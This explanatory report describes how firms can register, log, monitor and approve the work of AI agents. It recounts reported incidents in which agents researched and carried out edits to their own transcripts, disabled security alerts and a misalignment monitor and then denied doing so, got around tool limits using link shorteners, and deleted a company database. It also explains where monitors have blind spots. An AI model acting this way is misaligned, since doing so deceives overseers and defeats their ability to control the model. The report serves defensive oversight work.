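To stop refunds-01, Reilly disables its account. The policy check refuses its next request, and any credential it already has expires within two minutes. The model may still produce text, but it can no longer pay anybody. If the agent had a long-lived key instead, he would have to cancel it at every service that accepts it. Stopping an agent also leaves work half done, such as a refund that went out without an email to the customer, so somebody has to review its open tasks. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not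 a fact", so the wholesaler should try all this at a quiet time before it needs to.

### What Microsoft sells

Firms can buy software that does much of this. Agent 365, Microsoft's suite for managing agents, went on general sale in May 2026. Microsoft (2025) describes the suite's register as the single authoritative record of a firm's agents. According to Microsoft, the register lists each agent's capabilities, data sources and permissions, and identifies agents whose creators have left. Administrators can block an agent or assign it a new owner from the same screen.

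A companion product, Entra Agent ID, supplies the identities. Microsoft explains that each agent gets a unique identifier but no credentials of its own. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template from which the firm creates agents, and the blueprint obtains access tokens for them. Microsoft notes that agents inherit the permissions granted to their blueprint. This saves work when a firm runs a hundred copies of an agent, but it also means that one overly broad permission applies to all of them.

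In Microsoft's terms, an agent's "owner" is its technical administrator, while its "sponsor" is the person who answers for its purpose. Microsoft states in one part of its documentation that every agent identity requires at least one sponsor, but elsewhere only that an identity can have one, so a buyer should test whether the system blocks an agent without a sponsor.

Agents are also hard to pick out in some logs. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that administrators can filter sign-in records to show only agents. But Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach its services, do not separate agents from other identities. They record some agents as applications and others as users, so an investigator has to match them with the sign-in records to identify the agents. All of this comes from the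 seller's own documentation, which is good evidence of what the products contain but not of how many agents they miss.

### Standards are still under way

NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed building working examples from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. The project would at first cover only agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

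Progress since then has been partial. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the project was still collecting comments in November. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI, for "super intelligence", is its current term for AI.) The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at a similar stage. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that at its latest meeting, several of the task force's groups were discussing how to identify agents.

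A firm does not have to wait for them to finish. NIST points out that existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE can support short-lived, narrow credentials. SPIFFE gives running programs identities that they can prove cryptographically. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses both standards in production. The unfinished work mostly concerns long chains of delegation and agents that cross from one organisation to another.

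### Do tight permissions defeat the purpose?

An agent is useful partly because it can take steps that nobody planned. The invoice agent looked up the warehouse record although no rule required it. If a firm has to list every permitted step in advance, a conventional program would serve it just as well. Booth and colleagues ask the public how least privilege can work when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need.

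One way to limit agents is to set separate rules for reading data and changing it. Koch and Wellbrock describe three arrangements. In the first, the agent can search, compare and draft but cannot write to any system. In the second, it prepares a record or payment for a person to confirm. In the third, it completes narrowly defined standard cases alone and passes on every exception. The invoice agent could read orders and warehouse records freely under any of these arrangements. Broad read access has its own risk, because an agent that can read the whole customer list and send email can leak the list. The wholesaler can reduce that risk by letting refunds-01 email only the customer who complained.

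The amount of work a limit leaves for staff also depends on how many cases it catches. If refunds-01 handles 50 complaints a day and 46 of them are for less than £200, the limit sends four to Evans and her colleagues, and the agent still handles 92% of the complaints. If the limit were £20 and caught 40 cases, the firm would gain very little from the agent. Nair can judge whether the limit is too low by counting refused requests and looking at what happened to them. If staff approve nearly all the refunds between £200 and £300 after a proper check, she has a reason to raise the limit.

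The objection is stronger for research and programming, where the useful step is often unforeseen. A sandbox helps there because the agent can try anything on a copy, and changes reach the live system only after a person approves them or they pass a test. It helps less when the work depends on live systems, such as finding out why a website is currently failing. Koch and Wellbrock offer a framework but no field study, so their patterns do not show how much productivity a firm loses. For urgent repairs on live systems, firms probably have to accept some loss of speed to avoid repeating what happened to PocketOS.

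## How are agents recorded and monitored while they work?

As an agent works, its harness writes each step to an execution log, and monitors check the steps for signs of trouble, either before or after an action is taken. A firm needs both the log and the monitors even if it has limited its agents well, because an agent can make an expensive mistake without exceeding any limit. The wholesaler's refund agent, refunds-01, may pay up to £200 per order, so it could pay the same £86.40 refund twice and stay within its limit.

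### Reconstructing a double refund

Suppose this happens with the café's broken jars. The log of the job, slightly shortened, might look like this:

| Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Helpdesk | M. Evans assigns complaint 5512 (order 7731) to refunds-01 |
| 09:14:03 | Harness | Copy 3 starts; model version 5.1; standing instructions version 12 |
| 09:14:20 | Harness | Copy 3 looks up order 7731; result: £86.40, paid by card |
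| 09:14:31 | Harness | Copy 3 requests a refund of £86.40 |
| 09:14:31 | Policy check | Approved; no earlier refund in list (list updated 09:10); credential 881 issued |
| 09:14:33 | Payment system | Credential 881 used; £86.40 sent |
| 09:15:03 | Harness | No reply from payment system after 30 seconds; model receives a timeout message |
| 09:15:09 | Harness | Copy 3 requests a refund of £86.40 |
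| 09:15:09 | Policy check | Approved; no earlier refund in list (list updated 09:10); credential 882 issued |
| 09:15:11 | Payment system | Credential 882 used; £86.40 sent |

The payment system's first reply was lost, so the agent sent the refund request again, as a clerk might have. The policy check should have refused the second request, but it looked for earlier refunds in a list that was five minutes old. The wholesaler therefore needs to fix the policy check, for instance by making it count the credentials it has just issued. If the log had recorded only the two payments, Priya Nair, the agent's owner, would probably have blamed the model, even though a better model would have made the same mistake.

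The case can be solved by checking when the list was last updated. A log should record each decision and the information behind it. When a person approves an action, the log should include their name and what was on their screen. It also needs exact times from synchronized clocks, a job number that links entries from different systems, the agent and the copy of it that acted, the exact content of each request and result, and any handoff to another agent.

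The record should also include the model's full input. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions, that email is the main evidence. Running the job again cannot replace a missing record, because a language model can produce different output from the same input, and the supplier may have replaced the model since. Many models also write out reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping because it may contain a plan that the agent has not yet carried out. However, it is only a clue rather than proof, as with the PocketOS agent's explanation of its deletion.

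### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can write to its log can also erase the evidence of a mistake, even without an attacker's help. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's finding that the agents had researched at length how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, believing that a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

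A firm should also keep its monitors and their settings where its agents have no permission to change them, because a coding agent treats a monitor as just another piece of software. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two other incidents at OpenAI in which coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having removed a monitor.

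Firms usually keep the log in a separate store, where the harness (the software that runs the agent) can add entries but neither it nor the agent can remove them. Each entry can also carry a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes an entry, the fingerprints recomputed from that entry onward will no longer match the recorded ones. The firm has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, because an intruder who controlled the whole store could recompute and replace them all.

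Even a perfectly protected log can contain false statements, because the agent wrote some of the text. If refunds-01 adds the note "customer confirmed by phone", the log will keep that note whether or not anybody phoned. An investigator should therefore give more weight to entries from the payment system, which the agent cannot influence in this way, and check the agent's notes against them.

### Why logs grow so large

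The harness normally resends the whole history of the job to the model at every step. If a job takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the 50 inputs total 1,275,000 tokens, of which only 50,000 are new. A firm can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards, which cuts the volume by 96% in this example.

The remaining records can still be far more than people can read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation at OpenAI in which METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR used AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also had to worry about whether the AI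 was reporting the evidence correctly. Few firms will investigate anything on that scale, but a firm with a hundred agents should find out before an incident whether it can search its logs by customer, agent and type of action.

Searching is easier if all the systems describe events in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard formats for recording what software does, including conventions for language models and agents. A job is recorded as a trace, which is made up of timed steps called spans, and each span can record which step started it. The conventions standardize the names of details such as the model, the tool it called and the number of tokens it used. If the helpdesk supplier and the payment system both follow the conventions and pass on the same trace number, the wholesaler can assemble the table above with one search.

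A log in a common format can still be incomplete or insecure. OpenTelemetry's conventions omit message content by default because it can be sensitive and bulky, so a firm that keeps the default settings may learn that an agent read an email but not what the email contained. The conventions also don't specify who may delete entries or how long the firm keeps them.

### What different monitors catch

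The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that monitoring can detect problems such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It also cautions that many techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. A firm will probably need several kinds of monitor, because each misses things that others can find.

The cheapest kind of monitoring is a fixed rule, such as an alert when one customer receives more than three refunds in a month. It is fast and an auditor can read it, but somebody has to think of the problem in advance. An agent may also find a way around a rule without being told to. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching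 tool. A rule that checks only the address as written would miss this.

Software can also compare an agent with its own past behaviour. If refunds-01 usually takes eight steps to settle a complaint and one copy has taken ninety, that copy is probably stuck in a loop, and the software can flag it without a specific rule about loops. But a new agent has no past behaviour to compare, and a busy week after Christmas will set off false alarms. Slow changes are even harder to catch because the baseline moves with them, as it would if the average refund rose by £1 a week. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also warn that such tools may miss an attacker who has stolen a trusted agent's identity and acts much as the agent would.

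A second language model can monitor the agent and judge whether an action fits the task. It makes sense for refunds-01 to email the café about its jars, but not to request the addresses of every café in Leeds, even if its permissions allow this. The monitor can read the agent's actions alone or its written reasoning too, which can give earlier warning. Each check costs money. A prompt injection in a customer's email also reaches the monitor, so the monitor should have no tools except those for raising an alert or blocking an action.

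People can review a random sample of an agent's work. If refunds-01 and its copies decide 2% of refunds wrongly, a supervisor who checks 200 of them has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. The same sample is almost useless for finding rare events. If one action in a million is seriously harmful, a review of 200 actions has a one in 5,000 chance of including one. Sampling is good for measuring the ordinary quality of an agent's work, and it can also reveal errors that the automatic monitors keep missing.

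Finally, a firm can measure outcomes, such as how many refunds staff later reverse, how many customers complain, and how often the bank account and the books disagree. These figures can reveal mistakes that look fine in the log, because they do not depend on anybody spotting a suspicious step. However, they arrive late, and they are lopsided because customers will report a missing refund but may keep quiet about a double one. The firm also needs to measure something other than the figure the agent is working towards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts, which would make the uptime figure look excellent.

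### Blocking an action or reporting it afterwards

Some monitors hold an action until they have checked it, and others report it afterward. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so no report could have arrived in time. The break-in at Hugging Face took much longer. OpenAI's account, quoted by Henry, states that the monitor of written reasoning it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running at the time, so the claim is a reconstruction and not a test, but it illustrates that an alert can be enough only when the harm takes longer than the response.

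A monitor that can block actions delays every one, including the harmless ones. If each check takes two seconds, a job of 50 steps takes an extra 100 seconds. A wrongly blocked action also stops real work, perhaps in the middle of a job, whereas a false report takes a reviewer a few minutes, so a firm can use a more sensitive monitor if it only reports. A reporting monitor can also check a whole job, or a week of them, and detect that fifteen permitted refunds went to the same person, while a blocking monitor has to check each action before the later ones happen.

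It makes sense for a monitor to block actions that are hard to undo and only report on the rest. The wholesaler's monitor might hold payments and deletions but let searches go ahead. Some coding tools already use a blocking monitor instead of asking the user for permission. The firm also has to decide what happens when the monitor itself fails. If actions go ahead unchecked, nobody may notice for weeks, but if they stop, an outage at the monitor's supplier halts refunds. For payments, stopping is usually better.

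AISI, which studies AI agents, moved towards monitoring them in real time after an accident in one of its own hacking tests. In August 2026 it reported that agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed before resuming most of its evaluation work: it tightened limits on internet access, monitored tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs them.

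### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm's agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten people. Because almost every alert they checked would be false, these reviewers would be likely to dismiss a real one.

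A second check on the flagged actions helps a great deal. For example, it might keep 95% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in a day | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 9 (8.55) | about 20 | 30% |

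One person can now review the alerts in under two and a half hours, but slightly more harm gets through. The first monitor misses one harmful action a day and the second check wrongly dismisses another about every two days, so about three harmful actions get through every two days. A smaller firm gets fewer true and false alerts, in the same proportion. With 40,000 actions a day, the first monitor would raise about 40 false alarms daily and a true one about every three days.

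The calculation assumes that the second check errs independently of the first, but two copies of the same model with similar instructions probably do not. Both might flag an unusual but harmless refund to a closed account, in which case the second check would confirm the false alert instead of dismissing it. If the second check keeps half of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 500 remain, and the share of alerts that are real falls back to under 2%.

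Shared blind spots also matter for harmful actions that the first monitor does not flag. The second check in the table never receives these, so it cannot catch them. The firm could instead run a second monitor on every action. If that monitor also catches 90% and errs independently, the two together miss one harmful action in a hundred, or one every ten days. If both have the same blind spots, they still miss one every day, and it may be the same kind of action each time. An attacker who discovers which kind can use it repeatedly. Checks that work in different ways, such as a rule about bank accounts and a model that reads emails, are less likely to fail together. However, two independent monitors that cover every action produce about 2,000 false alerts a day.

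A firm also has to check whether its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. It can plant harmful-looking test cases among the normal work and count how many the monitor flags, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the monitor catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test cases may also be easier to spot than real harmful actions.

### How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

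The companies that make the models run many agents themselves, and they have more computing power and expertise than most of their customers. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, these companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automatic layers. Probes first look for warning signs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. A model then reviews the case, an investigative agent looks into it further, and an automated investigation follows before people respond. Quick tests can cover a lot of traffic, while slower ones need to examine only what the earlier tests have flagged. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits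 its current traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a good example of two-stage review, though of past transcripts and not of live work. An earlier search had found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts from agents with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

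The wider search found the four known cases again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, and a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. The first stage, at least, worked differently from the second. Both this case and the Hugging Face break-in were failures of coverage, because Anthropic's first search had left out the relevant transcripts and OpenAI's monitor was not running. An ordinary firm can guard against this fairly cheaply by comparing its agent register with the list of agents whose logs reach a monitor.

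The findings from everyday work have been milder. Besides the link shorteners, Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effect on the outside world minimal. The cases came from evaluations as well as internal use, so they do not show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary office work.

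Outsiders cannot yet judge how well this monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines monitors that review transcripts after the event and finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic had released information about theirs. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of these alerts get through later filters to a person. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and a later filter discards half of those alerts, for example, a person sees only 45% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

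The same analysis recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output that they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that those reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. A firm could ask its own security team for these four figures. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

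Laboratories can also examine a model's internals, which customers who rent the model usually cannot do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, and that better monitors of a model's activations have become more urgent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from its tests that more capable models are generally becoming harder to monitor.

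### Privacy and complete logs

A log complete enough for an investigator contains a lot of personal information. The record of the café's complaint includes a name, an address and perhaps a photograph of someone's kitchen. It also shows what Megan Evans typed, how often she corrected herself and when she went to lunch. If she asks an agent to help her write to the personnel department about an illness, her employer also has a record of that request.

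A model that reads everything staff write to an agent is also monitoring the staff. European and British data-protection law requires a firm to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs and to keep the data no longer than necessary. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office applied these principles to the workplace in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, which predates most firms' agents. Under the guidance, employers should have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means of achieving it and tell staff what they monitor and why. If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, employers must assess its effects first. In a survey that accompanied the guidance, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

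France's data-protection authority, CNIL, accepts that firms need logs for security, and in 2021 it recommended keeping them for six months to a year in most cases. It objects to using them for other purposes, and gives the example of an employer that uses security logs to count employees' hours. The wholesaler could do something similar without meaning to, because a manager may well want to see how quickly each clerk handles complaints once refunds-01 has recorded it.

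Short retention can also leave incidents undiscovered. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would probably never have found it. As a compromise, the wholesaler could delete the text of emails and conversations after six months but keep a basic record (times, agent, action, amount, credential number) for longer, and suspend deletion for any case under investigation. The basic record would be enough to explain the double refund but not to detect a prompt injection, because the evidence for that is in the email.

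If the firm computes the fingerprints from the full text, deleting one customer's complaint breaks the chain. The firm can instead store the complaint in a separate file and put only that file's fingerprint in the log, so that the rest of the chain still matches after it deletes the file. The harness can also remove card numbers and passwords before it writes anything, since investigators rarely need them and a thief could use them. The log may be the most revealing collection of data in the company, so the wholesaler should limit who can read it and record each time somebody does.

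## When should a person approve an agent's action, and do approvals catch mistakes?

An agent should need a person's approval for an action if a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo, and if such actions are rare enough for someone to read each request properly. People asked to approve everything catch few mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and did worse the more requests they had already answered.

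### From approving every step to checking afterwards

Suppose a courier loses a van carrying 300 of the wholesaler's orders. Priya Nair, who owns the refund agent refunds-01, has to decide how closely her staff should supervise the agent while it compensates the customers. A clerk could approve every action, including each search, which would mean answering 1,200 requests at four actions per order.

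The agent could instead submit a plan before it starts, proposing to refund every lost order below £200, email each customer and pass the rest to staff. Nair can read this in a minute and remember that some customers have already received replacements, which a clerk might easily miss when reviewing the 140th refund request. But the harness has to check the agent's later actions against the plan, or the agent could do things Nair never approved.

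She could also let the agent search and draft freely and require approval only for selected actions, such as refunds above £200. Or a clerk could watch the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Like a monitor that only reports, this is enough only if harm builds up slowly. The cheapest option is to review a sample of refunds the next day. This is too late to prevent the mistakes it finds, but the firm can correct them and stop the agent from repeating them.

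Many people mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners set limits in advance, watched agents work and reviewed results afterwards, adjusting the mix to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A plain "no" button does not separate the two. If the clerk refuses a refund because that customer has a replacement, the agent should go on to the next customer. If she refuses because the courier's insurer will pay everyone, it should stop issuing refunds.

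### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends that a person approve an agent's action when it is high-stakes, irreversible (such as a payment or permanent deletion), or unusual (such as choosing a delivery route twice the normal length). It describes how the automation company Dayos, before giving its internal IT requests to an agent, sorted them by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

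| Share of requests | Examples | If the agent gets it wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Little harm, fully reversible | The agent, once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Moderate harm, partly reversible | An engineer, after the agent has found the likely cause and proposed a fix |
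| 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Serious harm, hard to reverse | Staff; the agent does not handle these |

Most of this looks sensible, but the top row is too lenient. The IT department can withdraw access in a minute, but by then someone may have read a salary file. And if an impostor requests a password reset, the impostor also confirms it. A firm should therefore consider what can happen before anyone reverses an action, not just whether it can be reversed. Dayos, which sells the platform its agent runs on, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

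Which actions need approval also depends on the firm's other safeguards. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a recent copy that the agent's login can't reach. A payment that leaves the bank only after 24 hours is easier to correct than an instant one. When a firm makes a type of action reversible in this way, it can stop requiring approval for those requests.

### CodeBuddy's permission settings

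Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use its coding agent, CodeBuddy, which can write, test and release software. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy asks for approval according to the risk of the action:

- It reads files without asking.
- It asks before editing files, and the approval lasts only for that session.
- It asks before running a shell command, and that approval can be permanent for a project or command.
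- It asks before making network requests.
- For outside tools, it follows rules that allow, forbid or require a question, with an additional check when a new tool server first connects.

Each user or organisation can change these defaults for a project. A prototype with no passwords to live systems might get looser settings, while a project that handles customer data might get stricter ones.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it explains that a dense line of code will copy and compress a database without changing the original. If a command resembles one the user has approved but contains something suspicious, CodeBuddy asks for approval again.

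Approval requests need to be clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear, so some reports must fall into both groups. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

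The permanent approval for shell commands is the most doubtful part of CodeBuddy's design, since a shell command deleted PocketOS's database. The plain-language explanation also helps only if it is correct, and if the agent's own model writes it, it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the command. IMDA gives no figures on whether CodeBuddy's users catch more mistakes than other people do.

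### Ten thousand requests a day

Suppose a firm runs 200 agents and each makes 50 requests a day. Reviewing all 10,000 requests at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours a day, which is the work of more than ten full-time reviewers. If only 2% of the requests needed a person's approval, reviewing those 200 would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Thirty seconds is long enough to read a refund request but not to compare it with the delivery record. With the shorter queue, the firm could spend five minutes on each request, which would take about 17 hours of work a day, or roughly two people's time.

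A shorter queue can also give reviewers more reason to pay attention. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 requests are harmful and the firm's rules put 18 of those in the selected 2%. About one in 11 of the requests reviewers see should then be refused, compared with one in 500 if they reviewed everything. The other two harmful actions go ahead without review. If the rules miss most of the harmful requests, for example because the harmful refunds are all small, reviewing the selected 2% gives the firm very little protection.

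A supervisor also has to be available to respond. An agent that requests approval at six in the evening may wait until morning, and IMDA advises firms to deny the action by default when no supervisor is reachable. A firm that runs agents overnight therefore has to pay for night cover, accept the delay or give the agents only work that needs no approval.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortage of reviewers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Among the 802 developers studied, the average number submitted rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

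The company made up most of the difference with automatic review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This evidence is modest, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the measure misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company had measured its success by completed pull requests, which did not show how much less its people were checking.

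### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. It used whole sessions from Claude Code and almost a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

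That is plausible, but the data cannot show that these users catch more mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to take the next step themselves. The study did not count harmful actions that nobody interrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on the study, adds that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

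The habits of experienced users may also have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers started that way regardless of preference. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who did not trust it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and most of them concern programming, where tests can often reveal mistakes.

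Only 0.8% of the individual actions in the study appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the firm with 10,000 requests a day would have 80 for irreversible actions, and one person could spend five minutes on each. A firm whose agents mostly write to customers would have many more. Anthropic warns governments against requiring approval for every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from such advice, but the calculation above also supports it.

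### Does a 97% approval rate show inattention?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggested that many click without reading. This is called approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many routine actions. But the approval rate alone does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless.

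Users' other choices give Anthropic somewhat better evidence. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do not approve everything, although a person may reject a sound plan just because they prefer another. Also, 62% of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they answer, but these figures are ambiguous too, because overrides also become rarer when the agent improves.

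Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires giving them a request they should refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

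The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue. But even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little reason to fear a disaster, so employees protecting their own firm's data would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. When a model let routine actions through and passed the rest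 to the participants, they blocked 53.9%.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

Yan's participants read 18 plain-language requests and should have refused more than a third of them, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many technical ones. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though the people and the tasks also differed. But Yan's model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time, so showing people the right requests does not guarantee that they answer well. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may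 have been glad to have the call made.

People who carefully review an agent's output may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. The sample was not representative and the developers reported their own habits, but the result is a reason to doubt that warning staff about past incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

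### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative to asking the user. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, makes most of the decisions:

1. The harness lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also lets through narrow types of action that the user has approved in advance, but suspends very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program.
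2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes and restore earlier versions.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first check flags an action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
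5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot sway the decision with a persuasive but wrong justification, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans web pages and files for hidden instructions before the agent receives them.

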